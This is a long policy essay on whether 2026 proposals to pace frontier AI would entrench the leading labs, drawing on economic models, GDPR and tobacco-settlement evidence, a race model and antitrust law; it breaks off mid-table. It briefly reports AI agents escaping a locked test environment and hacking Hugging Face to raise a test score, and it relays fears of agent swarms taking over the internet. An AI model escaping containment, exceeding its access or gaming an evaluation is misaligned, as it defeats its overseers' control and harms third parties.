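# How to slow frontier AI development without entrenching the leading developers

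## The 2026 slowdown proposals and the charge that they protect the leaders

A slowdown of frontier AI development is any measure that makes the capability of the most advanced AI models grow more slowly than it otherwise would. A government could impose one by law, or companies could agree on one among themselves. Supporters mostly argue on safety grounds that researchers need time to understand and control one generation of models before the next arrives. The standing objection is that a slowdown might shield the frontier developers, the handful of companies that build models at or near the highest capability yet reached, from challengers. That harm, called entrenchment, is a lasting increase in the difficulty of entering the market or catching the leaders. The objection gained force in 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies came out in favor of slowing down.

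### How companies build and sell frontier models

A developer trains a language model by feeding a very large body of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing those numbers little by little until the network predicts the text well. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing software, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Training uses compute, the computing power of specialized chips in data centers. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also uses compute because every reply requires a new calculation.

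Most of the leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through chatbot subscriptions or per-use charges to businesses. This revenue, together with investors' money, pays for the compute that trains the next model, so a company with many customers can afford a larger training run than one with none. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that this need for compute has made developers dependent on the owners of cloud data centers and led OpenAI to partner with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's policy center CSET, argued that the economics of AI development favor incumbents and that the industry seemed likely to become less competitive. If this is right, the leaders' advantage was growing before anyone proposed to slow them, and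 a slowdown should be compared with a market that was already becoming less competitive rather than with an open one.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify these open-weight models without asking the developer. This lets smaller companies offer strong AI without paying for a frontier training run. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the most prominent holdout. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never advocated a ban. Anthropic wants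 mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The debate is about two kinds of slowdown. A pause stops progress for a time. Pacing, the term that caught on in 2026, limits the rate of progress without stopping it, so the leader keeps advancing.

### From the 2023 letter to the November 2026 essay

The first widely noticed proposal to slow AI development was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It called for AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the signatories. The labs did not stop. A public statement in October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

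A series of disclosures in 2026, listed in order in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, brought the idea of a slowdown inside the labs. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited software flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

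A week later, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to back it up, rather than a pause.

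The signatories turned to government because competition creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab might prefer that everyone slow down, but nobody goes first because a lab that slows alone risks losing to the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI's own comment, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world would at some point need to pace AI if development accelerated far enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, although his chief scientist had signed. In an article that Semafor summarized, he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

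Politicians were also divided. In a New York State Assembly statement (2026) in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement. The Trump administration leaned against a slowdown. A Treasury official quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

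In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 12 essay that shaped the debate, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two things had since changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him a swarm of agents acting as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, they could use it to reduce the risk greatly.

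He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that somebody can verify what the company promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law makes coordination difficult.
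- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that pacing in this sense did not mean halting training. He also thought American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

Three of Dario Amodei's rivals publicly agreed with him within nine hours of his essay's appearance at 10 a.m. Eastern, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, who now runs SpaceX's AI business, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. These were social media posts, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was not yet clear whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman soon added that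 OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was published on November 30 and sketched a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the industry. Amodei also described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", which is somewhat at odds with his company's call in June for a pause mechanism.

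### The charge of regulatory capture

Well before September, critics were calling this regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes its industry's rules to protect itself instead of the public. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, had been making this charge against Anthropic for some time. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks argued in August that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that these rules then drive out startups and open-source models. He compared the agency he foresaw to the DMV, the state office that licenses American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Sacks said that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considers it too powerful to centralize.

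Late on September 12, according to Berkowitz, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that the proposal was another bid for capture or an "election-season psyop". The challenge has some force, because much of the plan does depend on government help. But it is an odd test, because a lab that slows alone bears the whole commercial loss, which the July signatories had given as the reason no lab could do it. Anthropic has since taken unilateral steps that partly meet Sacks's challenge.

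In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, explained how capture might work. He compares it to drug companies designing the approval process for generic medicines and making it so costly that no generics reach the market. He argues that independent safety testing costs money, which Anthropic has. Restrictions on open-source models would drive out firms that lack billion-dollar training budgets, and their customers would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Complex compliance rules would also favor a company that can hire people to follow them, which a ten-person startup cannot do. Miller was writing on July 24, before the staff letter, about an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that fail safety tests. His argument is therefore about testing and compliance rules, and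 it applies to a slowdown to the extent that the slowdown depends on them.

Dave Karpf attacked the September plan itself, and from the opposite direction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes. He still regards the plan as a set of proposals that "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise once they get in its way. Anthropic is winning the race, he notes, and Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. (Kahn relays a report that put its revenue in August at an annual rate of $65 billion, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025.)

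Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators without that government backing, and how much. If they earn a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk, he argues, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He wants the government to do more, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could be far more aggressive with AI companies.

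Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is necessary, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens with a quoted demand that the companies stop pretending that antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel". The critics agree that the leaders should not write the terms of their own slowdown, but they agree on little else. Sacks and Miller want fewer rules, while Karpf and Noah want rules designed by someone outside the industry.

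Some defenders have responded to the suspicion about motives. O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. That may well be true, but it does not answer Karpf's objection, which already assumes good intentions. A rule can entrench the companies that proposed it even if they did not intend it to.

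### Amodei's reply

On August 15, four weeks before the September essay, Amodei gave his fullest answer on competition in a long post on X. Gavin Baker, an investor, had claimed on the podcast Sacks cohosts that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic flatly denied it. Amodei addressed regulation more generally, arguing, as Kahn reports it, that a regulation's effect on competition depends on its contents. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and cited as evidence two California bills that exempt companies below a certain size. He added that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate fair institutions. A formal court can feel elitist, he argued, but it protects vulnerable people better than a mob does.

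He conceded part of the critics' premise, writing that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute. He added that open-weight models only partly relieve this because they also need compute.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, mostly took Amodei's side. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if the big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is loose, because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model. The price of compute already keeps most entrants out of the frontier market, so we can learn little about it from the number of restaurants.

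The exemptions are better evidence, though they come from laws of a different kind. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and Amodei said he backed its exemption for smaller companies to protect startups. Such an exemption spares small companies the whole burden of the law. It would help challengers less under a limit on the rate of progress, because they are trying to reach the level at which the limit applies.

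In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a line that fits poorly with the August post. It could mean that no frontier developer would lose ground to another, or that they would all keep their advantage over everybody else. If he meant the second, he was describing as a benefit what Sacks describes as the problem. In November he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he also wrote that its strategy of drawing rivals toward safer practices works better when Anthropic is ahead, which gives the company a principled reason to stay ahead as well as a commercial one.

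Three hypothetical developers illustrate the disagreement. Developer A leads, with 100 units of compute and $40 billion in revenue. Developer B is six months behind, with 20 units and $1 billion, and Developer C is twelve months behind, with 5 units and no revenue. If the critics are right, a slowdown lets A keep selling its existing models and use the revenue to pay for tests and evaluators, while B and C face similar bills with far less money and may never get permission to build a model as good as A's. If Amodei is right, the rules restrict A but not C, and perhaps not B, so A's lead over both shrinks. A measure described as pacing could have either effect, depending on which developers it covers and what it limits.

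## Working out who would gain from a slowdown

A neutral slowdown can mean one with equal rules, where every developer faces the same limit whatever its size, or one that leaves challengers (developers behind the leaders and new entrants) the same chance of catching up that they would have had without it. Only the second is competition-neutral, and equal rules do not guarantee it. Suppose A leads B and C. A ban on all training treats the three alike and keeps A in front for as long as it lasts. A ban on models better than A's current one also treats them alike, but at first it holds back only A. A rule that exempted B and C by name would be unequal and would improve their chances.

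Judging whether challengers' chances have changed requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and that guess matters more than it might seem.

### Twelve months under four rules

Suppose a single score measures capability. A has 100 points, B has 76 and C has 52, and each gains 4 points a month. B is then 24 points, or six months, behind A, and C is 48 points, or twelve months, behind. The table shows their positions after a year under four rules, and when B and C would reach A's starting level if normal progress then resumed.

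| Rule for twelve months | A, B and C after a year | B's gap in points | B's gap in months | B and C reach 100 in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 148, 124, 100 | 24 | 6 | 6 and 12 |
| Total freeze | 100, 76, 52 | 24 | 6, once work resumes | 18 and 24 |
| Halved rate for all | 124, 100, 76 | 24 | 12, while the rule lasts | 12 and 18 |
| Ceiling of 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 and 12 |

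Halving every developer's rate of progress doesn't change the gap in points but doubles the gap in months. B is no worse off if customers compare the quality of the products on sale. But if contracts go to whoever first offers a new capability, B is worse off, because A now has each new level to itself for a year instead of six months.

Of these rules, only the ceiling closes the gap, and that assumes B and C keep gaining 4 points a month until they reach 100. A could also stockpile chips while the ceiling is in place and use them to regain its lead soon after the ceiling lifts.

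The result here depends heavily on the assumption that all three progress equally fast. Suppose B gains 5 points a month and A gains 4. Without a slowdown, B draws level in month 24. A year at half speed delays that to month 30, and a year's freeze delays it to month 36. If B gains only 3 points a month, the gap grows from 24 points to 36 in a year without a slowdown and to 30 at half speed, but stays at 24 under a freeze. So the same freeze harms a challenger that was catching up and helps one that was falling behind. If CSET is right that the AI industry is becoming less competitive, some challengers are falling behind, and even a crude freeze might do them less harm than the critics suppose.

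### How a slowdown could protect the leader

Many critics fear that a slowdown would consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026).

One danger is that the leader could sell its best existing product for longer. Without a slowdown, B matches A's current model in month 6. A year's freeze delays that to month 18, and A can keep selling the model in the meantime if the freeze exempts existing models. A year of sales at A's present rate is worth $40 billion, forty times B's annual revenue. Not all of that is a gain, because A would otherwise have sold newer models that year. But during the freeze, A's customers also keep building their software and habits around its products, which makes them harder to win over later. A limit on training doesn't prevent this. CSET identifies product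 distribution as one of the chokepoints in the AI market, and a company with established channels can keep extending them while its models stand still.

The leading developer may also mind the delay less than outsiders expect. CSET recounts how AT&T, while it had a telephone monopoly, kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market because it feared they would undermine its existing business.

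A slowdown also saves the leaders money they were spending mainly to keep up with one another. If A had planned to spend $20 billion on its next models and a freeze cut that in half, A would have $10 billion left for sales staff or for buying smaller companies. B and C would save much less because they spend much less. Advertising is a rough parallel, since companies in a mature market advertise partly to offset each other's advertisements. Several older studies found that restrictions on cigarette and alcohol advertising led to more concentrated markets.

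Investors' reactions could add to the effect. Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies might absorb their rivals after a railroad-style bust unless regulators act first. A slowdown need not cause a bust, but if it lowered investors' expectations of growth, C would suffer first because it has no revenue and depends on those expectations for funding.

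Compliance costs would also affect developers differently. If tests, audits and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, A would pay 0.125% of its revenue, B would pay 5%, and C would have to raise the whole sum from investors. A levy of 0.125% on revenue would instead cost B $1.25 million and C nothing. These percentages can mislead, though, because a developer trying to reach the frontier already has to pay for a very expensive training run, so another $50 million may change few decisions. It would matter much more to a small company that adapts existing models, if the rules covered it.

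George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) helps explain why leaders might welcome such costs. It argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each stand to gain a great deal from a favorable rule and can pay for lobbying, while each of their many customers loses too little to organize against it. Stigler expected industries to seek control over the entry of new rivals, among other favors. He also noted that small companies already in an industry often do well from regulation because they have votes and friends in politics, a point that critics of pacing rarely mention. When the United States limited oil imports, for example, the smallest refiners received the largest quotas for their size. On this theory, B might get decent terms, and the company most at risk would be C or one not yet founded.

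In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. If its rivals' costs rise, they charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own price. It gains whenever that price rises by more than its own average cost. Raising rivals' costs is cheaper than driving them out by selling at a loss, and it works even if every rival survives.

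The argument applies best to costs that grow with sales, such as a charge on every query. B owes the $50 million whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the bill gives B no immediate reason to raise its price. The harm comes earlier, when C's investors work out whether the revenue they expect will cover the cost of entering.

### How challengers catch up

A follower can avoid repeating the leaders' failed experiments by reading their papers, hiring their former employees and seeing from each new product what is possible. This helps most when the leader has stopped advancing, because what the follower is trying to copy no longer changes.

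Distillation is a more direct kind of copying, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 building a chatbot called Alpaca by training a small open model from Meta on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested how much such copies learn. Human raters at first judged their imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but closer testing showed that the copies had learned its style and little of its knowledge. Developers have since become better at distillation, but it still requires access to the stronger model's outputs, and a safety regime can reduce that access. A leader that keeps its most capable model from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos, leaves its competitors with much less to copy.

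Third, better training methods help challengers by reducing the compute they need. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that such methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. B has a fifth of A's compute, so it needs 2.3 halvings, or about 19 months, before it can train a model that performs as well as the best A can train today. C has a twentieth, so it needs 4.3 halvings, or about 35 months. In the example, B and C trail by only 6 and 12 months, so copying or buying more chips would have to make up the difference.

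More efficient training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of capability, but the leading developer uses them too. They therefore help challengers catch up far more when capabilities are capped than when the frontier keeps moving. A slowdown that stopped research into efficient training would remove this help to challengers.

Published estimates of the real gap mostly compare open-weight models with the best private ones. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2024 that open models had trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. By October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Kimi K3's performance in July 2026 suggests that the gap is still a matter of months. These figures are encouraging for challengers, but they come from benchmarks, and a company can match the leader's scores without matching its reliability or sales. They also don't measure the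 position of a new entrant, since some of the strongest open models come from large, well-funded companies. Many of these companies are Chinese, and an American slowdown might not cover them.

### Evidence from European data protection law

No government has yet slowed frontier AI in this way, so the evidence must come from other industries. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began to enforce on May 25, 2018, put new duties on almost every company that handles Europeans' personal data. Large and small companies faced broadly the same rules, so the GDPR is a useful test of how equal rules affect competition.

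Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, audience statistics and similar services. They scanned 27,303 sites, the most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, 14 times between May and December 2018, while appearing to be a visitor from France. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one of the two, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

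The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, and by 25% among advertising vendors. Google and Facebook account for the increase, since without them the index fell by 6%.

The websites chose which vendors to keep, and they may have thought a large vendor legally safer or simply better, so the burden of paperwork on vendors may not have been the main cause of the rise in concentration. Concentration rose by about as much on sites that showed visitors a privacy notice or consent request as on sites that did not, so visitors' choices do not seem to explain it. Similarly, under a slowdown, a bank that fears that regulators might withdraw B's model could choose A's even if B met every requirement at no cost.

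By the end of 2018 the overall concentration index was back within 1% of its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The increase might have lasted under strict enforcement. European regulators did not fine anybody in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have gone back to their old vendors because nothing had happened to those that ignored the rules. The study also lacks a good comparison group, because the law affected many websites outside Europe, and Johnson and colleagues trust their one-week results more than the later ones. They measured how many sites used each vendor and did not observe prices.

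Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, looked at entry instead, which is closer to C's problem. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that the law didn't only discourage apps that nobody wanted, which would have mattered less.

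Their explanation is that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. A developer launches an app if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost of development. When a law raises that cost and lowers the expected revenue, developers launch fewer apps, and some of the ones they drop would have been hits. Using an economic model built on these results, the researchers estimated a long-run loss to consumers of 32%.

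The finding about disappearing apps is weak. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was then removing old and low-quality apps from its store on a scale it had not attempted before. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, saw no comparable drop. Google had also changed how it reviewed and ranked apps, which could explain part of the fall in new apps.

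Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, so these results do not depend on Google's records. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The answers are self-reported, and the survey missed developers who had left the business. It is still fair evidence that the law deterred some entry, though probably less than the headline figures imply.

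How far this carries over to AI depends on how many companies a slowdown covers. The GDPR applied to millions of small developers for whom legal fees were a serious expense. A rule that applied to five or six frontier developers would deter few app makers, though it could affect competition in other ways.

### Evidence from the 1998 tobacco settlement

The American tobacco settlement is closer to a slowdown in one respect, because the leading companies negotiated terms that then affected everybody else. In November 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of smoking. The Master Settlement Agreement restricted their marketing and required yearly payments based on how many cigarettes they sold. In a 1999 speech giving his personal view, Jeremy Bulow, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the payments worked like a national tax of about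 35 cents a pack.

The four largest companies held about 98% of the market. They could pass the cost on to smokers as long as nobody undercut them, so they needed the small companies to pay as well. The agreement rewarded small companies that joined and penalized those that stayed out.

A small company that joined within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to a set level. In a court brief, the International Center for Law & Economics gives that level as the higher of the company's 1998 sales and 125% of its 1997 sales. The company could still charge the higher prices that the settlement had made possible, so the exemption was worth about 35 cents on every pack. Bulow calculated that a company with sales of $100,000 a month would gain $1.5 million a year. Liggett, the smallest of the well-known makers, held out for more. Philip Morris paid it $300 million for three declining brands with sales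 of $40 million a year, and paid half of that as soon as Liggett signed.

Companies that stayed out of the 1998 tobacco settlement had to pay large sums into escrow, to be held for decades in case the states won a lawsuit against them. A Cato Institute commentary points out that this applied even to companies founded later. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* explains that the states had a reason to enforce the rule, because the participating companies could pay them less if outsiders took market share. Bulow expected the rule to drive outsiders out of business.

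His most surprising argument is that the exemption for small competitors would weaken competition. The small companies would sell up to their exempt volume but have little reason to go beyond it. Knowing this, the big companies could raise prices without worrying about losing further customers. An exemption for B could work in the same way if it ended at a certain number of users, because B would have little reason to grow past that number and A would not have to worry about losing more users to it.

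In the first few years, however, outsiders and small companies did well. The major companies' combined market share fell from 98.2% in 1997 to 86.1% in 2003, according to *Cigarette Prices, Promotions, and Market Share*. The West Virginia Record's *Little tobacco companies growth could trigger settlement reduction* cites a lower estimate by the consultants Brattle Group, that small companies gained 8% of the market over the same years. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the prediction that outsiders would go out of business. Outsiders did well partly because the original state laws refunded most of the escrow money to companies that sold in only a few states. Many outsiders used this loophole until the states changed the laws.

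*Mapping of US tobacco industry* shows that by 2022 five companies again sold 95% of the cigarettes in the United States. Closing the loophole may have contributed, but so did mergers, and the industry was highly concentrated long before 1998. Market shares alone therefore can't show how much the agreement mattered.

A wholesaler and several cigarette makers that had stayed out challenged the arrangement in court and lost. In *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo*, a federal judge in New York heard the evidence and held that they had not shown that the agreement and its laws restrained outsiders' ability to compete. An appeals court upheld the decision, reasoning that the state had acted on its own and had not authorized private companies to restrain trade, according to FindLaw's *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010). The appeals judges also noted that the formula might raise payments disproportionately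 when a later signatory took customers from the original ones. They did not rule on whether this broke antitrust law, because none of the companies suing had joined.

These rulings count against Bulow's most alarming prediction, although a plaintiff's failure to prove harm does not show there was none. His account of the incentives holds up better, and it fits Stigler's observation about small insiders. The agreement rewarded companies that already had sales in 1997 or 1998, and a newcomer had no past sales to exempt. A slowdown that gave each developer an allowance based on its past size would treat C the same way.

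### The case for having fewer developers

So far a smaller gap between A and its challengers has counted as a good result. Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophes would disagree, because a close race gives every developer a reason to skimp on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

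When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake if the leader chooses a safety level *s* greater than Δ. To do so, the follower chooses a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back only if overtaking would not give it a higher payoff, which requires *s* to be at most Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. If the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance.

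More teams usually make matters worse. Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams always increased the danger when every team knew every team's capability, and also when no team knew even its own. When each team knew only its own capability, extra teams could reduce the danger if skill mattered much more than risk-taking, because they made it more likely that one team would be far enough ahead to be cautious.

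Under the model, there is a problem with the ceiling of 100, the rule that was best for challengers in the table. While the ceiling holds, nobody can win by skimping on safety. But it brings A, B and C level, so Δ is zero when it lifts, and the model predicts that they will then take no precautions at all. A freeze preserves A's lead, which gives A room for caution. Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows rests on similar reasoning.

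There are good reasons not to treat this as an argument for entrenchment. The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers sell one AI system after another and can lose customers or face lawsuits if a system does harm. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed to these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), though they too thought competition could weaken them. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of a race can itself make rivals more hostile and more willing to take risks, which corresponds to a higher *e* in the model.

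In the model, a team with no rivals chooses complete safety because it has nothing to gain from haste, but a real monopolist would still have investors to satisfy. The model leaves out most of Sacks's and Zuckerberg's concern about what a safe and successful winner might do with its power. It also assumes that each team sets its own level of safety. If a regulator could set a minimum and check that everyone met it, developers could be cautious without a long lead, and the case for protecting A's lead would be much weaker.

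## Choosing between an agreement among companies and a law

A regulator could set a common safety minimum or limit the pace of AI development. Frontier developers could also agree to either among themselves, probably faster than a legislature could act, and in 2026 some of their leaders asked for permission to try. The main obstacle is American antitrust law, which treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as among the most serious violations and leaves judges little room to excuse it for a good cause. The same law protects challengers from rivals who might combine to shut them out, so an exemption for these agreements may also remove that protection.

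### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only the unreasonable ones. In most cases they apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition. A few kinds of agreement are instead illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the defendants can't justify it or argue that it did no harm.

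The antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. That looks very much like a restriction of output. Suppose two developers both plan to release a better model in March and agree to wait until September. For six months, their customers pay for older models at prices that the new ones might have pushed down. Two steelmakers that agreed to idle their furnaces for half a year would harm their customers in much the same way, and a court would not consider their reasons for doing so.

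Per se treatment is likely but not certain. Courts sometimes decline to apply it when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when the product can't exist without some cooperation (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Supreme Court declined to apply it in a 1984 case about televised college football, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules, but it still struck down the colleges' limits on broadcasts.

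AI developers might well lose too, because even the rule of reason has no obvious place for safety. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results and that judges could not reopen the question for one profession, so anyone who thought engineering was an exception should take the argument to Congress.

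The case for pacing is close to the engineers' argument, since it holds that competition makes developers cut corners and that people may die as a result. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the developers. A badly designed bridge also endangers people who have no dealings with the engineer, so the main difference is the scale of the danger, and it is hard to say how much weight a judge would give that. The Court has not become more lenient since the engineers' case. In 2021 it unanimously rejected the argument that college sports should be excused from the Sherman Act because they served special social purposes.

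Developers would do better to defend an agreement by arguing that it helps competition. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common set of tests might help them compare products, which benefits competition. This argument works for shared testing and probably for exchanging accident reports. It is much harder to apply to a pause, which gives buyers fewer new products to compare.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

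The most detailed proposal for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme has no fixed start date. A failed safety test sets it off, in five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and does the same with similar models.
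3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model and investigates, perhaps with an auditor's help, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a set safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Who makes the commitment | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes | Risk, according to Felstead |
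|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody; developers respond to public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Developers, to one another | The other developers | The developers together | Considerable, probably per se |
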